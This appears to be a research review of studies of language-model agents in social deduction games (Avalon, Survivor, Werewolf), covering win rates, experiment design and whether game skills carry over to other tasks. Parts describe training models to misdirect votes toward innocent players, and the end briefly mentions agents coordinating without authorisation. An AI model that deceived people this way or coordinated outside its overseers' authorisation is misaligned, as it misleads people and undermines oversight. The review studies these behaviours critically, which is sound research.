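In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) had agents play live games of Avalon with people. Their agent, GRAIL, uses a language model for conversation and a separate probabilistic model for deduction.

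They illustrate the need for this with a simple puzzle in which two of five players are evil. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each failed team must have included one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, is good. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong, and the incorrect answer shown as an example gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.

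GRAIL works in four steps:

1. A neural network, trained on the records of more than 100,000 games, uses the teams, votes and mission results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil.
2. The language model reads the chat and judges whether each player now seems more suspicious, less suspicious or the same. This shifts the player's starting probability up or down from 50%, by a small amount early in the game and a larger one later.
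3. A factor graph, which links the probabilities, combines this evidence with the rule that exactly two players are evil.
4. The agent proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

In the human study, two people played the evil side against a good side of three agents and one person. The 44 participants didn't know that agents were playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini (p = 0.054). The 95% interval for GRAIL's win rate is about 38% to 88%.

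The researchers describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. But they ran no games with an all-human good side, so it is unclear whether four people would have done better or worse against the same novices. There is better evidence that GRAIL's votes on proposed teams distinguished those with an evil member from those without one more accurately than human players' votes did (p = 0.007).

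The comparison with o4-mini may also overstate GRAIL's advantage over other models. In games between agents, GRAIL won 75% of the time, the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 won 71% and o4-mini won 40%. Rahimirad and colleagues used o4-mini in the human study because DeepSeek-R1 was too slow and unreliable for live play.

GRAIL agents can win at Avalon without playing like people. They tend to repeat one another, which the researchers say makes them easy for people to detect. A version that ignored the chat when forming its beliefs still won 75% of its games against other agents, using a language model with only 8 billion parameters. A good record in Avalon is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what people say. GRAIL also plays only the good side, so its results don't show whether it could deceive anyone.

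GRAIL's estimates of players' roles were less certain in the human games than in games between agents. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception than agents. This is plausible, but novices who vote erratically would also be hard to read. Either way, testing an agent against other agents may overstate how well it can read people.

### A simulated *Survivor* without human contestants

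In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built a text version of *Survivor* for agents running on GPT-4. The agents explore an island, talk, and vote one another out. The study compares versions of the agent with each other, but not with human contestants.

In 23 eight-player games, giving agents extra instructions for setting goals and forming impressions of others made no clear difference to how long the agents lasted (p = 0.48). Personality sometimes mattered. In games with three "charismatic" and three "aloof" players, a charismatic player won 14 of 17, but with two charismatic and four aloof players, a charismatic player won 7 of 21, the share expected by chance. The researchers suggest that aloof agents respond less to charm and often walk away from conversations.

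Some agents quoted the television show's slogan, although the prompts used words such as "tribe" and "immunity idol" without naming the show.

The agents were also very agreeable. In one round with three players left, Marisol accepted an alliance with each opponent while the other could hear, and the two then voted her out. A researcher who looked only at alliance declarations would have expected her to be safe.

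Researchers could test whether people agree to alliances this readily by having them play the same text game. They could then compare the number of alliances, the size of the blocs and the round of the first betrayal. Records of the television show are a poor substitute because its contestants live together for weeks and compete in physical challenges for a large cash prize.

### Training models on Werewolf and Avalon

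Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models on these games. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model plays repeatedly, and a program adjusts it to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding only wins gave erratic results. In Werewolf, the average reward (1 means winning every game) reached about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

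The researchers therefore separated reading other players from influencing them. In the reading task, a model sees part of a game and predicts the hidden roles or teams. In the Avalon influence task, the other agents vote on a proposed team before and after reading the model's message, and the change in their votes measures the message's effect. In another influence task, set in a version of Werewolf, the trained model plays a werewolf's ally and tries to direct votes towards an innocent player.

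| Skill | Task | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | hidden teams in Avalon | from 55% to 78% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Reading | werewolves' identities | score from about 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Influence | team approval in Avalon | success up by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models |
| Influence | votes for a chosen innocent player | up by 2 to 29 percentage points across five models |

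Trying to influence other players can backfire if an agent reads the game badly. In a separate experiment that changed only the prompt, villages played by Qwen3-4B won 21% of their games with no extra instructions, 30% when told to track hidden roles, 12% when told to plan their influence, and 34% when told to do both. Coordinating well around a mistaken suspicion makes it easier for a village to execute an innocent player. But the influence instructions alone helped the other four models a little.

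Training both skills together had much larger effects. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Zhang and colleagues treat winning as a separate check because they didn't reward it directly, but they did reward intermediate events such as voting out a werewolf, which is how a village wins.

The trained model also controlled every villager, so the villagers may have learned to follow copies of themselves. Their influence scores could then rise without any of them becoming more persuasive to other models. Putting one trained villager among untrained ones would test this.

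The gains carried over to new opponents. The trained village won between 72% and 96% of its 100 games against each of nine other models. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each game and didn't test any model on a game it hadn't been trained on, in live play with people, or on another social task such as negotiation, so their results can't show whether the models acquired a general social skill.

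Raters also scored complete games blind, on a five-point scale. Training made the model much better at winning and raised its average rating for strategic correctness from 1.2 to 2.4. Its rating for human-like play rose only from 1.6 to 2.0, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

The paper attributes these ratings to human participants, but it also checks whether the results hold without an opponent model that overlapped with "the scalable evaluator". A language model may therefore have supplied some of the ratings.

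### What transfer would show

If training a model on Werewolf also made it better at negotiation, this would be stronger evidence of a shared skill than a correlation between Werewolf and negotiation scores across models. Models that do well at both may be larger or better trained. Comparing the same model before and after Werewolf training holds its size and earlier training fixed.

The comparison still needs a control, because any extra training might help a model follow instructions or use the required format. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of negotiations without extra training, a copy trained on Werewolf succeeds in 60%, and another copy trained equally long on number puzzles succeeds in 58%. Only 2 percentage points of the 10-point gain would then be specific to Werewolf. Testing several negotiation tasks with different wording would help rule out a trick that happens to work in both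 Werewolf and one of the tasks.

Successful transfer wouldn't make ordinary game scores good predictors of behaviour outside games. Two models not trained to play Werewolf might score differently because one makes more formatting errors or remembers more strategy guides. Failed transfer would also be hard to interpret, since a skill may matter in both settings even if a particular training method teaches it only for one.

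Transfer of a capability from games to other settings is also weak evidence of a model's propensity to use it. A model that learns to read other players may get better at spotting a supplier's bluff, but this doesn't show whether the model would bluff. If it became more deceptive after being rewarded for misdirecting votes, the training might have created that tendency, and the result would then be a warning about the training rather than evidence of how the original model behaves.

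### Testing a prediction in the AI Village

The AI Village can be used to test predictions about open-ended group work. Its agents share a group chat, have their own computers and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Unlike the agents in Emergence World, they don't need one another's votes to survive, so the Village is a better test of whether agents keep their word than of whether they would expel someone.

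GPT-5-mini kept its promises in Survivor and Dead Last much more reliably than GPT-4o did. To test whether this difference carries over outside the games, researchers could predict, before running both models in the Village, that GPT-5-mini will also complete more of the tasks it volunteers for. They could then compare what each agent promised in the chat with the files, emails and web pages it produced. People who don't know the game scores should judge whether each task was completed.

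A failure to complete a task might reflect poor computer skills, so the researchers should also assign similar tasks that the agents hadn't volunteered for. Suppose GPT-5-mini completed 80% of the tasks it promised to do and GPT-4o 60%. If they also completed 80% and 60% of the assigned tasks, the gap would probably reflect ability. If both completed 60% of the assigned tasks, promising would seem to make GPT-5-mini more likely to complete a task.

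A correct prediction about two models could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with different teammates and many more models. They should also check whether game scores predict task completion better than a general-ability test does. If the scores don't, the games add nothing useful to the prediction.

Rarer and more serious behaviour would be even harder to predict from game scores. In July 2026, large groups of agents coordinated without authorisation outside a game, but no published study appears to have used game scores to predict such behaviour. A credible study would have to record the scores before any incident and include comparable groups that could have coordinated but didn't.
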